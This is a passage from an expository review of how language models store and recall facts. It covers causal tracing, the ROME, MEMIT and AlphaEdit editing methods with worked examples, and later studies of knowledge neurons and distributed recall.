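Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, so the noise lowered it by about 18.5 points. Restoring a vector near the top of the network at the last word of the prompt recovered much of the loss, as expected, because the prediction is computed from that position. They also found an "early site" in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The largest average effect there was 8.7 points, at layer 15, although the probabilities in the paper's appendix imply about 6.5 points. Restoring one vector at the last subject token therefore recovered between a third and a half of the lost probability.

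A causal model doesn't always look up a subject at the last token of its name, even though that is the first position that can draw on the whole name. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive vector was at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was at "Mitsubishi". In both cases the first word is enough to suggest the answer.

The restored vector contains contributions from attention and feed-forward layers, so Meng and colleagues next restored these separately. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect. When they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last word of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

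A further experiment restored a vector at the subject but held all the feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. So the low-layer vectors seem to identify the subject, and the feed-forward layers above them have to process that information before it helps with the answer. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead did not make this difference.

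Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a vector representing the subject and add what the model has learned about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. This proposal builds on the view of feed-forward layers as memories by specifying where and when the model recalls a fact. It differs from what the work on knowledge neurons suggested, since Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank and found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. Meng and colleagues also applied integrated gradients, the technique used to compute those scores, to the vectors in GPT-2 XL. The results were scattered and did not pick out the early site.

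The pattern held for several types of noise and for models as large as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more in GPT-NeoX and GPT-J. The need to restore ten layers at once suggests that many layers each supply a small part of the answer, which is harder to reconcile with a precise location. Meng and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold a fact equally well, and they set out to test this by writing a fact into one of them.

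### A matrix as a memory

Their editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It takes up Geva and colleagues' idea of a key-value memory, but without treating each neuron as a separate memory. (Meng and colleagues describe that earlier work as a study of a masked model, though the model was causal.) In ROME, a key *k* is the list of all the neurons' activations at one position, and the value is the layer's whole output there. The layer's second matrix, *W*, turns one into the other:

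Wk = v

(*W* is the transpose of the earlier matrix *V*, because this formula writes vectors as columns.) A fact can now depend on a pattern across thousands of neurons, so it no longer needs one of its own.

Suppose that training has produced the matrix that best maps a large set of old keys to their old values. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₀ and the values as the columns of V₀. The best *W* in the sense of least squares then satisfies

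W C = V₀K₀ᵀ, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

To change a fact, ROME needs a new matrix Ŵ that gives exactly the value v\* for the key k\* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖², subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The standard approach to a problem with a constraint is to add it to the quantity being minimized, multiplied by an unknown vector Λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŴC = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

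Subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The constraint determines Λ. Multiplying both sides by k\* and requiring the result to equal v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the output the edit should produce and the layer's current output. The update is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one. The formula comes from earlier work on editing a convolutional network.

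A layer with two neurons shows what the edit does to other facts. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that every key produces itself as output. To make the key k\* = (1, 0) produce v\* = (0, 1), ROME computes Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and adds it to the first column of *W*. The new matrix is

Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
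| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The key (0, 1) has nothing in common with the edited one and keeps its output. The key (1, 1) overlaps with it and receives the whole change, although nobody asked for that. In general, the output for any other key *k* moves by the fraction

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

of the intended change. If the activations for "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre" are similar, moving the tower to Rome is likely to pull the museum some of the way along.

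The matrix *C* is meant to reduce this damage. Suppose the old keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The same calculation now gives Ŵ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The edited key still produces (0, 1), and (1, 1) keeps its output of (1, 1). The output for (0, 1), which was not among the old keys, changes to (1, 0). ROME concentrates the disturbance on inputs that are expected to encode few facts. A real layer has many more keys than dimensions, so an edit can't preserve all their outputs exactly, and least squares gives a compromise among them.

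Nobody knows which keys GPT-2 XL stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 activation vectors that the model produced on Wikipedia text. Because these included vectors for words such as "of" as well as for names, the edit protects the model's ordinary activity rather than a list of known facts.

The derivation works for any matrix that turns one vector into another, not only those in a transformer's feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. As with Irie and colleagues' algebra, being able to describe a layer this way is not in itself evidence that it stores facts.

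### Finding the key and the new value

To find k\*, the program runs the model on short texts that end with the subject, such as a few random words followed by "Space Needle". It records the neurons' activations at the subject's last token and averages them across the texts. The random words make the key less dependent on context. Without them, ROME's overall score on the main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

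The program finds v\* by trial and improvement. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a vector *z* and uses gradient descent to adjust *z* until the model gives the new answer. The loss has two parts:

−log P(new answer with z in place) + a penalty for changing the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a"

The second part is a KL divergence, meant to keep the model predicting that the Space Needle is a tower. Once it has k\* and v\*, the program applies the formula to layer 18. The whole edit takes about two seconds.

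The key does not depend on the relation. Every sentence about the Space Needle, whether about its city, its height or its architect, will produce much the same activations at "Needle" and so retrieve the new value. The edit can be specific to the city only if later layers use that part of the value and ignore the rest. In the knowledge-neuron edit, Dai and colleagues wrote the vector for the new answer directly into a few neurons' weights, whereas ROME's v\* can be any vector that leads the later layers to the new answer.

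A rank-one edit adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer of a model. Meng and colleagues had warned that people could use direct editing to insert misinformation.

### ROME against the other editors

ZsRE, the older of the two tests, measures whether an editor can insert true answers to questions. On 10,000 questions, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for plain fine-tuning and 99.4% for MEND after training on the same kind of questions. With this training, MEND and KnowledgeEditor both did better than ROME on reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts was between 23% and 25% for every method, close to the unedited model's 24.2%. Meng and colleagues concluded that this measure hardly detects damage, because a randomly chosen fact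 rarely has much to do with the edited one.

They built CounterFact as a harder test, with false answers to which the model initially assigns low probability. They derived its 21,919 records from ParaRel. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings of the query and ten queries about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the old answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The answer for these should remain Ankara. An edit counts as reliable if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and as general if the same is true for the rewordings. For neighbours, the old answer has to remain more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on these three criteria.

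| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Reliability | Generality | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% | 14.9 |
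| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

The other methods either failed to extend the change to new wordings or spread it to the neighbours. In the clearest example, training MEND on CounterFact raised its generality from 65.4% to 97.0%, but the edited model also rated the new answer more likely than the correct one for nearly every neighbour. ROME came within three points of the unedited model on neighbours and was almost as general as the best competitor. It did at least as well on GPT-J, with an overall score of 91.5.

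Knowledge-neuron edits, again with default settings, barely worked. They raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the new answer above the old one by only about six or seven percentage points compared with no edit.

The standard for success is low, because an edit passes even if the new answer has a probability of 3% and the old one 2%. This matters little for ROME on the original query, where the new answer led by 98 percentage points on average, but the average lead was only 63 points on rewordings. The neighbour score may hide some damage, since the new answer can become much more probable for a neighbour without overtaking the old one.

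Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and generality peaked at layer 18, in the region they had identified by causal tracing. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. But the agreement is between averages, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later reported surprising differences between causal tracing and editing results.

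For comparison, they fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, where attention had a large effect in the tracing experiments. After an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, this model could complete the original sentence with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described a symbol of France. The model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome and put it across from St. Peter's Basilica. This suggests that the attention edit taught the model only a response to one sentence, while ROME changed something the model uses in several.

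The edited model does not always write such sensible text. When Meng and colleagues changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. After an edit making Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model made up the claim that he invented the first vaccine. Such side effects are to be expected because the key contains only the subject, despite the penalty for changing what the subject is.

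Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the text from constrained fine-tuning, but they judged ROME's somewhat less fluent. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city will not necessarily name it when asked for that city's landmark, because that prompt has a different subject and therefore a different key.

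### Thousands of edits at once

ROME changes one fact per update, but bringing a model up to date may require changing thousands. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, an extension of ROME that solves for all the new facts together and divides the change among several layers.

For one layer, let K₁ hold the new keys, and let M₁ hold the values they should produce. ROME forces the layer to produce its one new value exactly. MEMIT instead adds up the squared errors on the old and new pairs and looks for the matrix with the smallest total. The best matrix W + Δ satisfies

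(W + Δ)(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

where K₀ and M₀ are the old keys and values and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix, WC₀ = M₀K₀ᵀ, gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁

*R* contains the old matrix's errors on the new facts. As before, the program has to estimate C₀ from text, which it does by averaging kkᵀ over a sample of keys and multiplying by a constant, typically 15,000. This amounts to assuming that the layer already holds that many average memories. A larger constant protects old facts better but makes new ones harder to write.

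In the two-neuron layer, where *W* and C₀ are the identity, MEMIT's version of the same single edit changes the matrix to [[½, 0], [½, 1]]. The edited key (1, 0) now produces (½, ½), halfway to the intended (0, 1). In exchange, the edit disturbs the related key (1, 1) less than ROME's does, moving its output to (½, 1½) instead of (0, 2).

Causal tracing on GPT-J had pointed to feed-forward layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all six. It spreads the change across them because Zhu and colleagues had found that edits do less harm when the weights move less. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the required change. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Since an edit to one layer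 alters the input to the next, MEMIT recalculates the keys and the remaining change after each edit.

The table shows the results after Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. In this test, an edit succeeds only if the model ranks the new answer first.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Accuracy on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
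| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J reproduced fewer of the inserted facts than the unedited model did, and almost none of the unrelated ones. ROME calculates *C* once, from the original model, so its formula doesn't specifically protect facts inserted by earlier edits, and each new edit can damage them. MEMIT avoids this within a batch by including all the new keys in one calculation. It also differs from ROME in using six layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes to the improvement.

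The last column comes from randomly chosen facts, the kind of measure that had failed to detect differences between single edits. It did detect ROME's collapse, but it is weak evidence of whether MEMIT disturbed close neighbours. The results show that feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-J can store thousands of new associations, but not whether the model's original facts are stored there.

### Edits that avoid the old keys

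MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so each batch of edits may still change the old outputs slightly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) studies how these changes can add up over a long series of edits. *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead allows only weight changes that leave the outputs for the old keys unchanged.

A change Δ leaves the output for an old key *k* as it was if Δk = 0. The null space of the old keys consists of all the directions at right angles to every one of them. If each row of Δ lies in that space, then ΔK₀ = 0 and

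(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer treats all the old keys as it did before. AlphaEdit gets such a change by multiplying an ordinary update by a projection matrix *P*, which removes whatever part of each row points along the old keys.

In the two-neuron layer, suppose that (1, 1) is the only key to protect. The null space is then the line through (1, −1), and the projection is

P = [[½, −½], [−½, ½]]

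With C equal to the identity, the ordinary ROME edit adds the row (1, 0), multiplied by Λ = (−1, 1). Projecting that row gives (½, −½), which is doubled to (1, −1) so that the edited key still receives the full change. The new matrix is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The key (1, 0) produces (0, 1) as intended, and the output for (1, 1) is unchanged, whereas the ordinary edit changed it to (0, 2).

In a real layer, the keys point in so many directions that hardly any direction is at right angles to all of them. The method therefore looks for directions in which a large sample of keys barely varies and treats those as the null space. This makes the protection approximate and dependent on the sample. In the example, the edit changes the output for the key (0, 1), which was not on the protected list, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

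The restriction can also hinder the edit. If the key for the new fact were (2, 2), its projection would be zero, and no permitted change could alter its output, because any change that did would also alter the output for (1, 1). Real keys are unlikely to align so exactly, but the more closely a subject's activations resemble the protected ones, the smaller the projection of its key and the larger the weight change needed to write the new fact.

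## The view that recall is spread across the network

Being able to write a fact into one layer does not show that the model normally stores facts there. On the distributed view, a model recalls a fact by using many layers together, including attention, and no small set of neurons contains it. Supporters of this view have to explain why researchers keep finding neurons that seem to matter for particular facts. One explanation may be that researchers would find such neurons for almost anything they searched for. Niu and colleagues tested this by applying the knowledge-neuron method to English grammar.

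### One neuron for "this" and another for "these"

Niu and colleagues used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They hid the word before the noun, and BERT had to predict "this", "that", "these" or "those", much as it predicts a city when given a query about a capital. They put each of 283 combinations of one of these words and a noun into 1,000 sentences. They then used integrated gradients to look for neurons that recurred across the sentences, as Dai and colleagues had done with rewordings of a fact.

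One neuron in the tenth of BERT-base's 12 blocks was identified for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, in the eleventh block, was identified for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither was identified for words of the opposite grammatical number.

The full results are less clear-cut. The search returned a neuron in the last block for at least 90% of the combinations with "this" or "that", but also for 3% of those with "these". Niu and colleagues left this neuron out because it didn't separate singular from plural well. When BERT had to choose the form of the noun instead, as in "Craig explored that grocery store", the search returned more than 20 neurons for the singular alone.

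Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less probable, along with "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. Judging from the changes on Niu and colleagues' conference poster, the probability of "those" fell by about 60% and that of "that" roughly tripled, so the ratio between them shrank by a factor of about eight. If "those" had been 100 times as probable as "that" beforehand, it would still be about 12 times as probable afterwards and would remain BERT's top choice of the two. The effect on accuracy was correspondingly small.

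| Sentences | Correct before | Correct with the neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nouns | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular nouns | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Adjective before the noun | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective before an irregular noun | 97.4% | 95.4% |

The word "scattered" also became less probable without the plural neuron. Grammar allows it with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but people mostly use it with plurals. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

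They also compared how consistently the method picks out neurons for grammar and for facts. For each prompt, they scaled the list of neuron scores to length one. They put the *n* lists side by side in a matrix and calculated

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value. If all the prompts have the same pattern of scores, R² is 1, and if the patterns have nothing in common, it is 0. (For two prompts, it equals the size of the cosine between their lists.) The grammar tests on the poster scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and six factual relations scored between 0.26, for religion, and 0.68, for musical instruments. The neurons for both were mostly in BERT's top layers.

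Sharing layers is weak evidence that facts and grammatical number share a mechanism, because a method that scores neurons only at the blank would probably favour the top layers for any kind of query. The R² scores are more informative. They show that Dai and colleagues' search finds neurons for grammatical number at least as consistently as for most of these facts, so finding such neurons doesn't show that a model has a special place for facts.

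### What ROME's edits leave unchanged

Niu and colleagues went further and concluded that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", or regularities in how words go together, which do not amount to knowledge. The grammar experiments alone don't establish this, because a layer that stores which words go with "horses" could also store which city goes with "Ireland". Nobody had claimed that feed-forward layers stored only facts, and most of the patterns Geva and colleagues found were phrases, topics and grammatical habits. The experiments do count against the idea that a few neurons hold everything the model uses, since BERT still chose correctly about 95% of the time without those neurons.

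Niu and colleagues also repeated ROME's causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with grammatical sentences. They could no longer distinguish the early site at the subject, where feed-forward layers had mattered most, from the late site at the end of the prompt, where attention had. Many of their traces for single facts didn't show the division either. Meng and colleagues' result was an average over 1,000 facts, which can have two clear peaks even if many of the individual traces do not, so it is poor evidence about where a model retrieves any particular fact.

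Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits carry over to statements that mean the same thing. In their symmetry test, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". In their synonym test, a model edited to give linguistics as the philosopher Anaxagoras's field should also identify him as a linguist.

| Model | Edited relation | Edit takes effect | Test | Score on the test |
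|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.8% | Synonym | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.4% | Symmetry | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.8% | Symmetry | 25.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Capital of | 100% | Symmetry | 33.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Capital | 100% | Symmetry | 33.6% |

The symmetry scores are low, as expected, because ROME's edits apply only to prompts with the same subject. The same limit applied when Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache. The model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain", which ROME treats as a different subject. They also changed the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is", and the model still used the right verb for "The pilots". They count this as a failure to change the rule, but ROME is meant to leave other subjects unchanged.

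The synonym test for fields of work is fairer, because both sentences are about Anaxagoras and so use the same key. The edit still carried over only a little more than half the time. Meng and colleagues' program searched for a vector that makes the model output "linguistics", and such a vector does not necessarily make it output "linguist" too.

Whether these results show that a model lacks knowledge depends on the definition of knowledge. Petroni and colleagues require only that a model fill in the missing object, which even BERT does for many facts. Niu and colleagues also require that someone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital accept every equivalent statement. An unedited model may get both directions right only because its training text contained both, in which case it has learned two associations instead of one fact. The symmetry results suggest that GPT-2 XL works this way,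 at least in part. That supports the association view, but an association between "Canada" and "Ottawa" can still be stored in a particular part of the network, so the results leave open whether feed-forward layers store it.

### Recall in three steps

Even if feed-forward layers store the association, information about the subject still has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, and only attention can carry it there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in causal models by blocking attention. They prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier words over several neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, the blocked words could be the subject,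 "Angela Merkel", or the relation, "mother tongue". They found that information about the relation reached the last position first, and information about the subject arrived in higher layers.

From this and further experiments, they proposed that recall takes three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. For Merkel, these might include her language, her country and her profession. Geva, Bastings and colleagues call this enrichment.
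2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

In this account, attention does more than in Meng and colleagues' proposal, where it only copies what the feed-forward layers have retrieved. Geva, Bastings and colleagues took cases where the answer was the top token of an attention layer's output and looked up the answer's rank in the subject vector the layer had drawn on. The average rank was 999.5, so attention had promoted the answer over many other candidates rather than passing on the subject's top token. But a few very poor ranks can raise such an average a lot, and reading a vector from the middle of the network as a list of words is unreliable.

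To test whether the first step, enrichment, is necessary, they gave the attention layers subject vectors from earlier in the network, before enrichment was complete. Extraction then succeeded up to 50% less often. Enrichment therefore matters, but about half of the extractions still succeeded in the worst case. The early vectors must already contain some of the attributes, or the model must get them from elsewhere.

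How much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than feed-forward layers do. Its experiments block the output of each attention or feed-forward layer directly, because holding outputs at their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues did, doesn't suppress the influence of attention enough. Early attention may matter partly because it has to combine the pieces of a name. If a model can't connect "Angela" with "Merkel", it will fail to recall her language, regardless of where that fact is stored.

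### Several layers and more than one route

To find out how many layers enrichment needs, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that can process a subject's name and still lead to the right answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly.

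The procedure first finds the layer at which the model can stop processing the name. It copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer, unchanged, into all the layers above. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no further processing in those higher layers. The path ends at the earliest layer for which this works.

The program then looks for layers below that point that it can skip. It runs the model on a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and saves the vectors. To test whether the original name can skip layers 0 to 3, for example, it feeds Merkel's token vectors directly into layer 4 and gives the skipped layers Gates's vectors. In those layers, later positions can then attend only to information about Gates. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary, but if it changes to "English", the program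 skipped too many.

The search always takes the longest jump that works and repeats this until it reaches the end of the path. In Hochman and colleagues' example, a jump to layer 5 fails and a jump to layer 4 works. From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. To look for an alternative path, the program runs the same search but lets the path end anywhere in the network.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
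|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average number of layers in a path | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Average last layer, counting from 0 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of an alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts needed several layers. The paths often skipped layers, though this was much more common in Qwen than in LLaMA, where two thirds of the paths used every layer from the bottom to the end of the path. For about a third of the facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

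Hochman and colleagues concluded that facts are stored "in a distributed way across multiple layers". Their experiments show that several layers are necessary, but not that each of them stores part of the fact. They say that a layer on the path may extract the answer from its weights, prepare the name so that another layer can do so, or convert the result into a usable form. A single layer could therefore store Merkel's language while four others prepared the name or converted the result. The method also can't distinguish between attention and feed-forward parts, because each step in the path is a whole layer that includes both.

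The alternative paths are harder to reconcile with storage in a single location. They tend to use different, deeper layers, and it would be strange if a fact stored in one early layer could be recalled without it. But Hochman and colleagues count any path that isn't identical to the first as an alternative, so some alternatives may still include the layer that matters. They also leave open whether a model ever uses the alternatives when nobody interferes with it. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the program gave the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's own earlier vector instead of one for Gates, LLaMA's alternative paths ended almost four layers higher on average, though the number of layers in them hardly changed.

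The vector at the end of a path doesn't contain everything the model needs, either. When LLaMA had only that vector and the layers above it, with Gates's vectors everywhere below, it gave the right answer for 55.5% of the facts. For the rest, information from the name must have reached later words in the prompt at more than one depth. Recall therefore involves several positions as well as several layers.

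### A neuron for Barack Obama

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found evidence that seems to contradict the distributed view. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single feed-forward neuron could often determine whether the model recalled facts about a person or place. This is similar to the idea of "grandmother cells", brain neurons that each respond to one person or thing, whose existence neuroscientists have long debated.

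They looked for neurons that respond to an entity whatever the question is about. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran the model on prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They recorded each neuron's activation at the end of the name, rescaled it relative to the neuron's activity on ordinary prompts, and calculated

score = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

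A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24 because it responds less consistently. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate for each entity, and 99% of these candidates were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. However, Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can appear consistent by chance.

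They therefore tested how changing each candidate neuron's activation affected recall. When they multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 similarly reduced recall of facts about their own entity without disrupting the model.

Yona and colleagues then tried to make the model recall an entity without naming it. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and put an average of many entities' vectors at that position. Then they activated the entity's neuron, such as the one for Obama. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. The right answer was among its top five tokens for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They tried nine activation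 strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best one, so the 63.3% is probably optimistic.

The neurons respond to more than one form of a name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, as did "FBI" and its full name, and "Paris" in several scripts. But Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid also share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end with the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured activations at the end of the name. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to a word such as "Madrid" rather than to a particular entity.

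The effects were much weaker in models from other families. The last column counts the entities from the middle column that also passed the test with "X", using up to five neurons each.

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities recalled with "X" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

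Hochman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needs about five layers on average to process a name, which makes Yona and colleagues' result for an instruction-tuned version of the model particularly relevant. Even with up to five neurons for each entity, Yona and colleagues could bring back only five of the 40 entities whose neurons had passed the suppression test.

In Qwen2.5-7B, Obama's neuron adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, and later layers have to turn this into an answer. So even in this model, the findings don't imply that one neuron stores the facts. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to distributed circuits. On this reading, a model might use a single neuron to identify Obama and many layers to recall where he was born. This contradicts only a strong form of the distributed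 view, in which no single neuron could matter much.

### Twenty prompts in the last layer of GPT-2

Balogh (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Darkness Visible*, arguing that knowledge neurons control how information flows through the network and store no facts. He had previously labelled 27 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small as "routing" neurons because their activity indicated how that layer would change a prediction. He then used integrated gradients to find the 20 most influential neurons in that layer for each of 20 factual prompts.

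On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons for each prompt were among the 27 routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. (This is reported as a 36.5-fold increase, but the paper's figures give about 41.) Eight of the routing neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If the neurons stored particular facts, they should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. When Balogh set the 20 neurons for each prompt to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points, whereas Dai and colleagues had found a relative fall of 29% in BERT.

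This rise is puzzling, because integrated gradients should give a neuron a high score only if switching it off lowers the probability of the answer. The neurons may have interacted when Balogh switched off 20 at once. Or he may have ranked them by the size of their scores regardless of sign, which would include neurons that lower the answer's probability. In that case we could learn little from the experiment about Dai and colleagues' neurons, which were chosen for raising that probability. Dai and colleagues also kept only neurons that recurred across several wordings of a fact.

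Balogh's paper is a preprint by a single author who lists no institution, and it covers only the last layer of one small model. On the three-step account, the model has usually retrieved the fact before that layer, so supporters of that account would also expect to find little factual recall there. Balogh acknowledges that middle feed-forward layers promote correct answers, and he leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT. His claim that ROME only changes routing has little support, since ROME edits a middle layer of a much larger model. The experiments are too limited to overturn the earlier results, but they do illustrate a weakness of attribution.

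### Why influence differs from storage

Suppose one part of a network produces a vector *c* that represents a country's capital, and a neuron elsewhere scales it by a number *g* before it reaches the output:

output = g·c

Setting *g* to zero stops the model from naming any capital, so attribution would give this neuron a high score for both Ireland and France. But *g* is the same for both countries, so it can't specify either Dublin or Paris. Balogh compares such neurons to highway signs, which affect where people go without containing the destinations.

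Copying activations from one prompt to another can reveal the difference. If the experimenter copies *g* from the prompt about Ireland into the one about France, the answer stays "Paris", but copying *c* changes it to "Dublin". This shows that *c* carries the answer, but not which weights produced it. "The capital of Ireland is" doesn't contain "Dublin", so the model's weights must supply it somewhere, and every later vector that depends on the answer may carry it too. Causal tracing has the same limitation, since it restores vectors without identifying where their contents came from.

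Yona and colleagues suppressed the neuron by multiplying its activation by −3. This reverses and triples the neuron's contribution instead of just removing it, which could push the model away from Obama even if it could have recognized him without the neuron. The test shows that the neuron can strongly influence recall, but finding out whether recall depends on it would require setting the activation to zero.

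A part of the network can also store a fact but have little influence if another part holds a copy. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier findings that some parts of a model take over only when others fail. The alternative paths they found suggest that this may be common in factual recall. Knowledge neurons may therefore store a copy of a fact even though removing them has only small effects, but it cannot be the only copy the model can use.

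For five pairs of countries, Balogh copied the activations of the 20 most influential neurons from one country's prompt to the other's, and the first country's capital never became noticeably more probable. This is a better test of what the neurons contain than switching them off, but five pairs in the last layer of GPT-2 Small are too few to settle the question for BERT or for the middle layers of larger models.

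## What a successful edit shows

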